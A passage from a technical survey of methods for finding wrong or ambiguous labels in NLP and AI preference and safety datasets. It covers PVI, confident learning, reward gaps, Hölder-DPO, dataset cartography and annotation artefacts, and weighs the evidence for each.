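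This result follows almost directly from the definitions. A prediction counts as correct when the model gives the recorded label the highest probability, and PVI is the logarithm of the recorded label's probability, adjusted for how common that label is. When there are two equally common labels, PVI is positive for every correct prediction and negative for every incorrect one. Correct and incorrect predictions would therefore differ in PVI even if every label were right.

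More relevant evidence comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who read the ten CoLA test sentences with the lowest PVI, from −4.62 to −2.61 bits, and judged some to be mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed.", labelled ungrammatical although "chew" doesn't need an object. But the lowest-scoring sentence, "Wash you!", seems correctly labelled ungrammatical.

The ten lowest-scoring SNLI pairs also include both wrong and correct labels. In one pair, which scores −7.90 bits, the first sentence describes a woman laughing, and "The woman is not laughing" is wrongly labeled as following from it. Another pair is correctly labeled, since women enjoying a game of table tennis are playing ping pong. It scores even lower, at −8.71 bits, presumably because BERT had not learned that the two names refer to the same game.

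So PVI can bring errors to the top of a list, but an auditor cannot use this check to estimate how many to expect. The people who proposed PVI did the judging themselves, looked at ten examples per dataset, and did not judge a random sample for comparison.

### Checks against real errors

Larger studies have checked closely related scores. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to flag suspect labels in well-known test sets, and crowd workers then checked those labels. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

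A year later, Chong and colleagues used a simpler method. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on the training data and ranked held-out examples by loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded label. When all labels are equally common, ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by PVI. They also averaged the probabilities from three such models.

Five crowd workers checked each flagged label in two sets of reviews, IMDB and Amazon. Recon, a set of legal documents, had expert labels to compare with the original ones. Chong and colleagues inserted realistic errors into the other test sets, using labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final label. In the table, precision is the share of flagged examples that were errors, and recall is the share of all errors that were flagged.

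| Dataset | Source of the errors | Precision, confident learning | Precision, average of three models | Recall, flagging twice as many examples as there are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Original labelling | 0.41 | 0.69 | not measured |
| Amazon reviews | Original labelling | 0.51 | 0.66 | not measured |
| Recon legal documents | Non-expert annotators | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
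| TweetNLP-5 (parts of speech) | Dissenting annotators, 5% of labels | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| SNLI-5 | Dissenting annotators, 5% of labels | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| TweetNLP-M (parts of speech) | Majority vote of crowd workers, 20% of labels | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

On IMDB, about two in three flagged labels failed the check. But the check was loose, because a label failed whenever fewer than three of the five workers endorsed it, even if they could not agree on a replacement. When Chong and colleagues re-examined the 1,310 IMDB reviews that confident learning had flagged, workers agreed on a new label for 183 and reached no majority for 358, so most of these "errors" are probably ambiguous examples. If the reviews ranked by loss are similar, the precision for plain mistakes is far below 0.69.

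Most of the improvement over confident learning came from using a better model. The confident-learning figures come from simple classifiers built on word vectors, and applying the same correction to the stronger models changed little. Across many models and settings, lower task loss correlated with higher precision in finding errors (r² = 0.94). DeBERTa-v3-base is small by current standards, so a current model would probably find more of the scattered errors.

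Chong and colleagues also found that human errors are harder to detect than random ones. Randomly flipped labels had distinctly high losses, but the losses of human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels. Testing a method only on random flips will therefore overstate how well it detects human errors.

### Asking language models to label again

An auditor can also use a model not trained on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) gave four language models, including GPT-4, examples from four datasets about factual consistency, meaning whether a source supports a text. They averaged the models' probabilities over four prompts. Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the average disagreed with the recorded label, without seeing the label or the models' answer.

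In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The recorded label was "inconsistent". The language models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the authors also judged the text consistent.

Re-examination found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. A little under half of the disagreements between models and labels were label errors, rising to over two thirds where the models were more than 95% confident. The error rates for the datasets are probably too low, because nobody re-examined the labels that matched the models' predictions.

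Nahum and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier after removing or flipping the training labels that the models confidently rejected, which improved its performance by up to 4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help.

### Reward gaps in HH-RLHF

The most direct evidence for alignment data comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap. To check whether the gap reflects label quality, the researchers scored a held-out validation set, sorted it by average gap and asked GPT-4 to relabel the pairs.

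GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. GPT-4 can be wrong, but in the same project it agreed with human judges on 91% of comparisons between model outputs, nearly as often as the humans agreed with one another (93%). This is good evidence that many of the lowest-ranked pairs have labels that a fresh reader would reverse.

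Wang, Zheng and colleagues then divided the training data into tenths by reward gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Flipping the labels in those tenths and training again produced much better models. When the researchers flipped only the labels in the lowest tenth and trained on the whole dataset, the reward model's probabilities settled near 0 or 1 after about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 without flipping.

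The flipping experiments are weaker evidence than they look. The pairs in the lowest tenths were selected because their labels contradict the ten reward models. A model trained only on these pairs therefore learns roughly the opposite of what the ten models learned, and a model trained on the same pairs with flipped labels learns roughly what they learned. Both results would appear even if the pairs were matters of taste on which these annotators held the less common view.

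How the models compare also depends on the test labels. The standard reward model did better than the models trained with flipped or softened labels when tested on the original validation labels. When tested on labels from GPT-4, its accuracy fluctuated, while that of the other models remained stable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the standard model had overfitted to noise. But flipping may also have moved the reward model away from the crowdworkers' preferences and towards GPT-4's.

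Finally, they used the reward models to train assistants by reinforcement learning. Correcting or softening the suspect labels made training steadier. GPT-4 judged the resulting assistants clearly better on 100 harmful prompts, but the improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary ones.

### Hölder-DPO

A developer can change the loss so that suspicious labels affect the model less, instead of training normally and looking for those labels afterwards. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) propose such a loss, called Hölder-DPO, in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*.

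Ordinary DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ(−gap), where the gap is computed from DPO's log-probability ratios. This weight is 0.12 for a gap of 2, 0.88 for a gap of −2 and 0.99 for a gap of −5. A wrong label with a large negative gap, meaning the model confidently disagrees with it, therefore gets nearly the maximum weight.

Statisticians call a loss *redescending* if the influence of an example falls back to zero as the example becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that neither DPO nor four published variants of it have this property. In Hölder-DPO, the influence of a flipped pair has an extra factor of σ(gap)^γ, where they set the constant γ to 2. The factor is 0.78 for a gap of 2, 0.014 for a gap of −2 and about 0.00004 for a gap of −5, so a label to which the model gives a very low probability has almost no influence.

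When training starts, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so every gap is zero and every label counts equally. As the model learns the majority pattern, the labels that contradict it gradually stop counting. The same can happen to correct labels on unusual pairs.

The method finds suspect labels in three steps:

1. Train the model with Hölder-DPO and compute σ(gap) for every pair.
2. Estimate the share of wrong labels from these probabilities.
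3. Rank the pairs by σ(gap) and flag that share from the bottom.

The ranking is the same as ranking by PVI computed from this model. What is new is the estimate of how many pairs to flag. Because wrong labels have almost no influence, the trained model describes only the correct part of the dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues calculate how far they must scale the model down to fit the whole dataset, and take the scaling factor ξ as the share of correct labels:

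ξ = [(1/N) Σ *p*ᵢ^γ] / Σ *p*ᵢ^(1+γ)

Here *p*ᵢ is σ(gap) for pair *i* divided by the sum of σ(gap) over all N pairs. If three quarters of the pairs have the same high probability and the rest have a probability near zero, ξ is 0.75 and the estimated share of wrong labels is 25%.

The derivation assumes that fewer than half of the labels are flipped, and that a model of the clean data would give every flipped label a probability near zero. The second assumption fails when the two responses in a pair are close in quality. If the true gap is 0.5, the correct label has a probability of 0.62 and the flipped one 0.38. Ambiguous pairs can also inflate the estimated share of wrong labels. Suppose no label is wrong, but the model gives half of them a probability of 0.9 and the other half, which come from ambiguous pairs, 0.5. With γ = 2, the formula gives ξ = 0.87, which implies that 13% of the labels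 are wrong.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on labels they had flipped themselves. In one test, GPT-2 models learned to continue film reviews, and an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. The estimated error rate was accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped, but levelled off above that. With 40% flipped, the estimate was 24%. Of the pairs the method flagged, 93% had been flipped, so it caught about 55% of the flips. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% and recall to about 86%, while precision fell to 83%. But an auditor wouldn't know the true error rate, and so couldn't tell which γ to trust.

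Results were nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses. This test was easy because the flips were random and a model could detect them just by recognising GPT-4's style. The sentiment test was also easier because the researchers had removed pairs whose true rewards were close.

On the original HH-RLHF, with no planted flips, the method estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a matching share of negative gaps, but a dataset with many close calls could produce both figures. When Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged pairs, they often found a harmful request that both responses had answered. Such pairs are ambiguous rather than mislabelled, and flipping their labels would not help. Whichever loss they used, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses more often after the flagged pairs were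 removed. PrefCleanBench, a wider comparison of cleaning methods, is a better test of whether removing pairs helps.

### Safety labels

Safety labels should suit this approach better than preference pairs, because annotators agree on them more often. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for errors in 11 sets of safety labels, including those in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF.

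Zhu, Wang and colleagues look for wrong labels without training a classifier. They use a pretrained model to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and assume that an example has the same true label as its nearest neighbours. An exchange labelled "safe" is suspect if most of its neighbours are labelled "unsafe". To decide how many examples to flag, they count how often an example's label matches those of its two nearest neighbours. From these counts they estimate how often annotators label safe texts "unsafe" and vice versa, then flag the corresponding share of each class.

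The method flagged 6.96% of labels in BeaverTails, 4.46% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 15.11% in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 12.36% in its red-teaming data. It flagged between 2.22% and 5.74% for each of seven kinds of label on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The average over all 11 sets was 6.16%. These figures come from the algorithm, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe them as "not fully verified by human annotators".

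Some of the examples are convincing. In BeaverTails, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant replies that this cannot be done legally. The method changed the recorded label from "unsafe" to "safe". The overall rate for BeaverTails is also plausible. Two annotators who were each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of exchanges, the same rate that Ji and colleagues measured.

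For the two datasets with the highest rates, the method found real faults in the labels, but these came from how Zhu, Wang and colleagues converted the data, not from the annotators. Anthropic's harmlessness data records only which of two conversations is less harmful. Zhu, Wang and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", even if both were harmful. They acknowledge that this step introduced most of the noise. For the red-teaming data, they gave each turn the label of its whole conversation. In one flagged exchange, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The exchange is harmless in itself, but it was labelled "harmful" because of the rest of the conversation.

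The assumption about neighbours is also doubtful for this kind of data. A refusal and a detailed answer to the same dangerous question share most of their words and may lie close together, though only the refusal is safe. If most responses to a question are unsafe, the method could flag the one good refusal.

Correcting the labels improved safety classifiers, but the size of the gain depends on the test set. BERT's accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 88.4% to 92.1% when the test labels were treated the same way as the training labels, but only from 91.6% to 92.1% on a test set of consensus labels. Most of the larger gain therefore probably came from making the test labels more predictable.

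### Mistakes that follow a rule

The main objection to this use of low scores is that a model also learns systematic errors, and then gives them high scores. For example, the crowdworkers tended to prefer replies with broken web links. Suppose that when only one reply in a pair has such a link, they choose it 80% of the time, and that the other reply is always better. A reward model that has learned this habit gives the linked reply an 80% chance of being preferred. The wrong labels then have a PVI of 1 + log₂ 0.8, or 0.68 bits, and the correct labels have a PVI of 1 + log₂ 0.2, or −1.32 bits.

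An auditor who flips the lowest-scoring labels would turn these correct labels into errors. Hölder-DPO would reduce their influence during training.

In the TweetNLP tests by Chong and colleagues, flagging was better at finding errors from a dissenting annotator than errors shared by most crowd workers. In TweetNLP-5, 5% of labels came from a dissenting annotator, and 66% of the flagged labels were wrong, about 13 times the rate in a random sample. In TweetNLP-M, 20% of labels were wrong because they followed a majority of crowd workers who had disagreed with experts. There, 48% of the flagged labels were wrong, 2.3 times the rate in a random sample.

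Systematic errors also distort the accuracy an auditor measures. The models trained on the two datasets both scored 89.3% against the noisy test labels. Against expert labels, the TweetNLP-5 model scored 92.8% and the TweetNLP-M model scored 82.0%. The TweetNLP-M model had learned many of the crowd's mistakes, and repeating them counted as correct when it was scored against the noisy test labels.

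Similar errors may be common in safety data. Ethayarajh and colleagues studied a hate-speech dataset in which certain terms from African-American English predict the label "offensive" even when the writer isn't using them offensively. A model trained on such labels would predict them easily, so an auditor who reads the lowest-scoring examples first would be unlikely to see them.

Language models that were not trained on the dataset, like those Nahum and colleagues used, have not learned its errors. When the researchers corrected the test labels, the measured performance of every such model rose but that of a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier fell, which suggests that the classifier had learned some of the errors. The comparison favours the language models, however, because the researchers corrected only labels that differed from those models' predictions. Language models also have systematic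 preferences, and an auditor who relies on them may replace the annotators' habits with the models' preferences.

The crowd's errors in TweetNLP-M were measurable only because 17 experts had labelled the same tweets. An auditor of preference data could do something similar on a smaller scale by having experts relabel a random sample from the whole ranking, including the highest-scoring pairs.

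## The case that hard and ambiguous examples should be kept

A low PVI score can also mark a correct label on something the model has not learned yet. One of the lowest scores in the SNLI test set belongs to the correctly labelled pair about table tennis and ping pong. If an auditor deleted a pair like that from training data, the model would lose a chance to learn that both names refer to the same game. Many researchers who select training data by difficulty therefore keep the examples that an auditor looking for errors would read first.

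### Dataset cartography

The classic evidence for this view dates from 2020 and concerns text classifiers, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced the data map. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on four datasets for five or six epochs each. After every epoch they noted the probability that the model gave each training example's recorded label. For an example (*x*, *y*) and a run of E epochs, they computed three numbers:

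- **Confidence:** μ = (1/E) Σₑ *p*ₑ(*y*|*x*), the average probability of the recorded label
- **Variability:** √[(1/E) Σₑ (*p*ₑ(*y*|*x*) − μ)²], the standard deviation of that probability
- **Correctness:** the share of epochs in which the model predicts the recorded label

Suppose an example has two possible labels, and a model gives the recorded one probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 over six epochs. The example's confidence is 0.55, its variability is 0.26 and its correctness is one half. If the recorded label instead got 0.05 in every epoch, the confidence would be 0.05 and the variability would be zero.

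The map plots confidence against variability. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call these easy-to-learn. A smaller group, which they call hard-to-learn, has low confidence and low variability because the model gives the label a low probability throughout training. They call the high-variability examples "ambiguous", meaning ambiguous to the model. Careful annotators may still agree about such an example, so "high-variability" is a clearer name for this region.

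The points form an arch partly because of arithmetic. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so variability cannot exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is confidence. It can reach 0.5 only if confidence is 0.5, and it must be small when confidence is close to 0 or 1.

### Training on one region at a time

To find out which examples matter, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on a third of each dataset, chosen by confidence or variability. They tested these models on data from the same source and from elsewhere (out-of-distribution data), where patterns specific to the training set help a model less. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence, and WSC is an older set of similar puzzles. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences. NLI Diagnostics is a hand-written test for models trained on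 SNLI. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the columns headed "new" show the out-of-distribution tests.

| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC (new) | SNLI | NLI Diagnostics (new) | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
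| Third with the highest variability | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

The high-variability third beat the full dataset on all three out-of-distribution tests, and results on MultiNLI were similar. The highest-confidence third scored 69.4% on WinoGrande, the worst result of all, and 83.9% on WSC, below the random third. Some of the gains are tiny, such as the 1.6 points on WSC, which amount to about seven of its 424 questions. The gain on Adversarial SQuAD is firmer, at roughly 120 of 5,324 questions. Selecting the high-variability third requires first training a model on the full dataset to draw the map.

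Difficult examples were not enough by themselves. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the 17% of WinoGrande with the highest variability, it did no better than chance, although it could learn from a random 17%. Replacing a tenth of the high-variability subset with easy examples fixed the problem, and on WinoGrande itself the model then beat the one trained on the random subset. Adding too many easy examples made performance worse again.

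### Errors in the hard-to-learn region

Swayamdipta and colleagues also expected to find wrong labels among the hard-to-learn examples. They flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels, choosing easy-to-learn examples because their labels were unlikely to be wrong already, and trained again. The flipped examples moved to lower confidence, and some to higher variability. A linear classifier could then separate flipped from unflipped examples perfectly using confidence alone, but using variability alone it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 70%.

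This is an easy test, since a wrong label on an obvious example stands out. The classifier was less exact on the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels or the classifier's verdicts. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, against 13% of the unflagged ones. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. These percentages count mislabelled and ambiguous examples together.

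These counts also help explain how low-confidence examples can contain errors and still make good training data. A third of SNLI is about 183,000 examples, twelve times as many as the classifier flagged. Most of the hard third was therefore probably labelled correctly, with too few errors to outweigh the correct examples.

The result can be very different with noisier labels. In *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024) built a Romanian dataset of sentence pairs from Wikipedia. They labelled the training pairs automatically, based on the phrase that linked the two sentences, such as "in contrast" or "therefore", and then removed the phrase. People labelled the test pairs. A model trained on the hardest third of the training data put nearly every test pair in one class and was right 31% of the time, compared with 73% for a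 model trained on everything. Poesina and colleagues suggest that the cause was overfitting to hard cases, and possibly wrong labels. A model trained on the high-variability third also reached 73%, but did much worse on the rare classes than the model trained on everything.

That hardest third also contained every training example of the two rarest classes, 3,892 pairs in all. Deleting it as suspect would have removed both classes from the dataset. A rare category of harm in a safety dataset could disappear in the same way, because a model that has seen few examples of a category tends to give its label a low probability.

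### Data maps and PVI

PVI and confidence both rise with the probability of the recorded label. Ethayarajh and colleagues drew a data map of the SNLI test set with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found that PVI closely tracked confidence. Mean PVI was highest for the easiest tenth of examples, lower for the tenth with the highest variability, and lowest for the hardest tenth. This is largely expected from how the two scores are defined, so they do not provide independent evidence that a label is wrong.

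A data map adds a record of how the model's prediction changed during training. PVI is computed from one finished model, so it depends on when training stopped. In the example above, the label's probability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. If the two labels are equally common, the example's PVI is 0.85 bits for a model from the fourth epoch and −0.74 bits for one from the fifth. An auditor who saw only one of these scores would judge the example either easy or suspect, while the map shows that the model's prediction kept changing. This instability reflects the model more than the annotators. On SNLI, variability added little information about annotator agreement once confidence was known.

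PVI has a null model and a meaningful average, so an auditor can use it to compare how much usable information different datasets contain, whereas the coordinates on a data map only place examples within a dataset. The auditor can also remove part of the input and measure how many bits are lost, which helps in looking for artefacts.

Data maps are also poorly suited to reward models, which developers often train for a single epoch. One epoch gives only one probability per pair, so there is no variability to measure. Swayamdipta and colleagues point out that researchers could instead record probabilities every few steps, ignoring the first few while training settles.

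### The small-gap argument

For preference data, the usual version of this view is that pairs with small reward gaps teach the most. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give two reasons. The first concerns the gradient, which determines how far one pair moves the model. For DPO, its size is

σ(−gap) × ‖∂gap/∂θ‖

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The first factor is 0.5 when the gap is 0 but only 0.05 when the gap is 3, so the model learns little from pairs it already gets right by a wide margin. The second reason is entropy: the model's uncertainty about the label is a full bit at a gap of 0 but only 0.28 bits at a gap of 3.

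Both reasons hold for pairs with a gap of zero or more, but they conflict for negative gaps. At a gap of −3, the entropy is again 0.28 bits, while the first factor of the gradient rises to 0.95, a weakness in DPO that Hölder-DPO addresses. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable and leave them out of the argument. But their method ranks pairs by the signed gap and keeps the lowest tenth, so it first picks the pairs with the most negative gaps, which an auditor looking for wrong labels would also pick.

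The gradient argument also gives little information about the second factor, which measures how much a parameter change can alter the gap. If two responses are almost identical, most changes raise or lower both probabilities together, so this factor is small. Such a pair can have a gap of zero and still teach the model almost nothing.

The experiments are more favourable than these objections suggest. Qi and colleagues computed gaps with a version of Llama 3 already trained with DPO, then trained other models on the 10% of each dataset with the lowest gaps. They tested reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better response higher. They tested assistants trained with DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares the assistant's answers with a reference model's. The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy and length-adjusted AlpacaEval win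 rates, both in per cent.

| Dataset | RewardBench: lowest-gap tenth | RewardBench: random tenth | RewardBench: full set | AlpacaEval: lowest-gap tenth | AlpacaEval: random tenth | AlpacaEval: full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

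The selected tenth of the data beat a random tenth every time. It produced a better reward model than the full dataset only for SHP, a collection of human preferences. The results for assistants were better, clearly so for Skywork and RLHFlow.

The overall Skywork scores combine large changes in opposite directions. Training on the selected tenth raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 69% to 78% but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 84% to 61%. On SHP, keeping only the lowest 5% cut overall accuracy to 63%, compared with 71% for the lowest 10%. Wrong labels at the very bottom of the ranking could explain this drop, but so could having too little data, and Qi and colleagues did not report results for a random 5% for comparison.

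These results seem hard to reconcile with the HH-RLHF experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in which reward models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing. On the same company's preference data, Qi and colleagues' lowest tenth gave 70.5% accuracy, close to the full dataset's 71.1%. The most likely explanation is that the two groups measured different gaps. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used reward models trained on the labels being judged, while Qi and colleagues used the implicit reward in an assistant's own probabilities, computed with a model that somebody else had trained. *Less is More* (2025) reports that implicit gaps correlate only weakly with those from a separate reward model, and that pairs with a large positive gap on one measure can have a strongly negative gap on the other. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select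 Preferences for Alignment?*, also find that the two measures often contradict each other on the same data. A negative implicit gap is therefore probably much weaker evidence of a wrong label than a negative gap from a reward model, and the tenth that Qi and colleagues kept may have contained fewer errors than its low ranking suggests.

Other researchers have found that training on pairs with small gaps does harm. Gao and colleagues report that training on pairs with a high held-out loss lowered win rates by 9.4%, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also finds that small-gap pairs perform poorly. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gets better results from wide gaps and attributes this to lower label noise, since a judge is less likely to misrank two very different responses.

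The argument is stronger before anyone has labelled the pairs. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used implicit gaps to decide which pairs to send to annotators, and found that choosing small gaps generally worked better than choosing large ones or choosing at random. Since there is no label yet for the model to contradict, a small gap means only that the model cannot separate the responses. An auditor, by contrast, has to check whether existing labels are right.

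### Alignment Data Map

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, argue that the quality of the responses matters as well as the gap between them. Two responses can have similar scores because both are good or because both are bad, and a model probably learns more from a pair of good ones. They score every response to a prompt and plot the mean of the scores against their variance. For a pair, the variance is gap²/4, so ranking by variance is the same as ranking by the absolute gap.

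Despite the name, this map has little in common with dataset cartography. Its axes describe the responses, and it can be drawn without tracking a model's training or knowing the labels. Low variance here means that the responses score about the same, whereas low variability in cartography means that the model's prediction hardly changed during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues found the high-variability region most useful.

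Lee and colleagues scored responses in three ways:

1. GPT-4 judges each response, using the ratings already in UltraFeedback.
2. A published reward model, ArmoRM, scores it.
3. GPT-4o writes a reference answer, and a smaller model measures how close the response is to it in meaning.

They divided the prompts into three equal regions, with the highest-variance third in one and the rest split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. In the main experiment, they scored 19,579 UltraFeedback prompts using reference answers. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on each region with the original UltraFeedback labels, using both DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen copy of the model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

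| Training data | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 18.19 | 17.54 | 6.81 | 5.32 |
| Random third | 13.47 | 4.90 | 6.82 | 4.77 |
| High variance | 8.59 | 4.23 | 6.86 | 5.03 |
| Low variance, low mean | 11.55 | 5.17 | 7.20 | 5.20 |
| Low variance, high mean | 17.73 | 25.24 | 6.65 | 5.79 |

When Llama was trained with SimPO, a third of the data beat the full set by a striking margin of nearly eight points. With DPO, the same third fell slightly short of the full set on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct. For Mistral, the AlpacaEval differences are too small to mean much. Results on a second dataset of 5,240 human-labelled pairs were also close.

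The 25.24% also needs some caution. Lee and colleagues report the best result reached at any point in training, which favours runs whose performance fluctuates. They repeated one experiment with three random seeds, and there the full set scored higher, 18.0% to 16.8%. They describe this experiment as the SimPO one, but its figures match their DPO results. The selection may also have favoured a style that the judge rates highly, because the reference answers came from GPT-4o and a smaller model of the same family judged AlpacaEval. That cannot fully explain the result, because selecting with ArmoRM gave an even higher 27.59%. Selecting with GPT-4's ratings gave 16.28%, a little below the full set.

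Their ablations are the most useful part for the small-gap argument, because they show that close pairs were worth little more than random ones unless both responses were also good. Under SimPO, Llama reached only 6.30% when trained on the third of the data with the lowest variance, whatever its quality, compared with 4.82% on the third with the highest mean and 4.90% on a random third. Under DPO, a random half of the low-variance region scored 13.73%, against 13.47% for a random third of the whole dataset. PVI cannot distinguish close pairs of good responses from other close pairs, since it depends on the gap between the two rewards and not on their level.

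Lee and colleagues also tracked how often the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one during SimPO training. This rate was high from the start in the high-variance region, which supports the claim that the model learns little from pairs with wide gaps. The rate started low and rose steadily in the low-variance, high-mean region, but improved only slightly in the low-variance, low-mean region.

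### Using the map to check labels

Lee and colleagues also use the map to look for wrong labels. For each prompt, they compute the cosine similarity between the recorded ratings of its responses and their own scores for the same responses, and treat a low value as a warning. One flagged prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard* and requests a short answer. One response correctly gives just "LaVern Baker". Another says Cher, then adds an unrelated question about a poem. GPT-4 had rated the wrong response 3.25 and the right one 2.75.

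To test the method more widely, they trained Llama on the 1% of UltraFeedback with the highest similarity and on the 1% with the lowest. With DPO, the first model won 30.3% of its MT-Bench comparisons and the second won 25.6%. MT-Bench has only 80 questions of two turns each, so the difference is seven or eight answers. With SimPO, the first won 30.0% and the second 30.9%. Differences on Evol-Instruct were about a point or less. When they replaced the suspect labels with labels based on their own scores, six of the eight results improved, mostly by small amounts. Only a few of the flagged labels were checked by hand, so the test gives no estimate of how many were wrong.

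Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of disagreement when all the numbers are positive. In the "Jim Dandy" example, GPT-4's ratings were 3.25, 2.75, 3.0 and 2.5 and the map's scores were 0.22, 1.0, 0.08 and 0.11, a similarity of 0.67. If the same four ratings had been in the same order as the map's scores, the similarity would have risen only to 0.74. But if the map's scores had been 0.70, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.76, the reverse of GPT-4's order, it would have been 0.99. A low value mostly shows that the scores are uneven. This may be why Lee and colleagues found many of the low values in the high-variance region, and the two 1% samples therefore probably differed in more than label quality. A rank correlation would have measured disagreement better.

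The scores are not reliable enough to overrule annotators. On the human-labelled dataset, they favoured the annotator's choice in about 68% of pairs. If an auditor treated every disagreement as an error, nearly a third of the human labels would be suspect.

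## The case that very easy examples are suspect

The HH-RLHF pair about a singer's home address, in which the chosen response refuses, has a PVI of almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for a pair. A model could reach that score by learning that home addresses are private. But if most chosen responses in the dataset opened with an apology, a model could reach the same score by checking for the apology. The score doesn't show which part of the input the model used, because PVI only measures how well a model predicts a label.

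A model takes a shortcut when it predicts labels from an artefact. Shortcuts make examples rank as easy. An auditor looking for wrong labels reads the easy examples last, and a developer who selects hard examples discards them without reading them. Some researchers therefore treat high usable information as a reason to check where it comes from.

### Labels predicted from half the input

The best-documented shortcuts are in natural language inference, the task in the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets. To build SNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write three new sentences (hypotheses): one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. A model must then classify each hypothesis as one of these three kinds, which should require both the premise and the hypothesis.

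Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier, which uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, correctly labeled 67% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with 35%.

The classifier succeeded because the crowdworkers' writing habits differed by label. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the true hypothesis is that there are "at least three people" on the dock, the possible one is that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one is that she is *not* taking money for them. Across the dataset, vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with true hypotheses, and words such as "nobody"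 with false ones. Possible hypotheses tend to be longer than true ones. The instructions may have started some of these habits, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues also split the test set by whether fastText had classified each example correctly. One of the best models of the time scored 93% on the examples fastText got right and 73% on the rest. Some of that difference would appear even without artefacts, because examples that one classifier gets wrong are often hard for others too.

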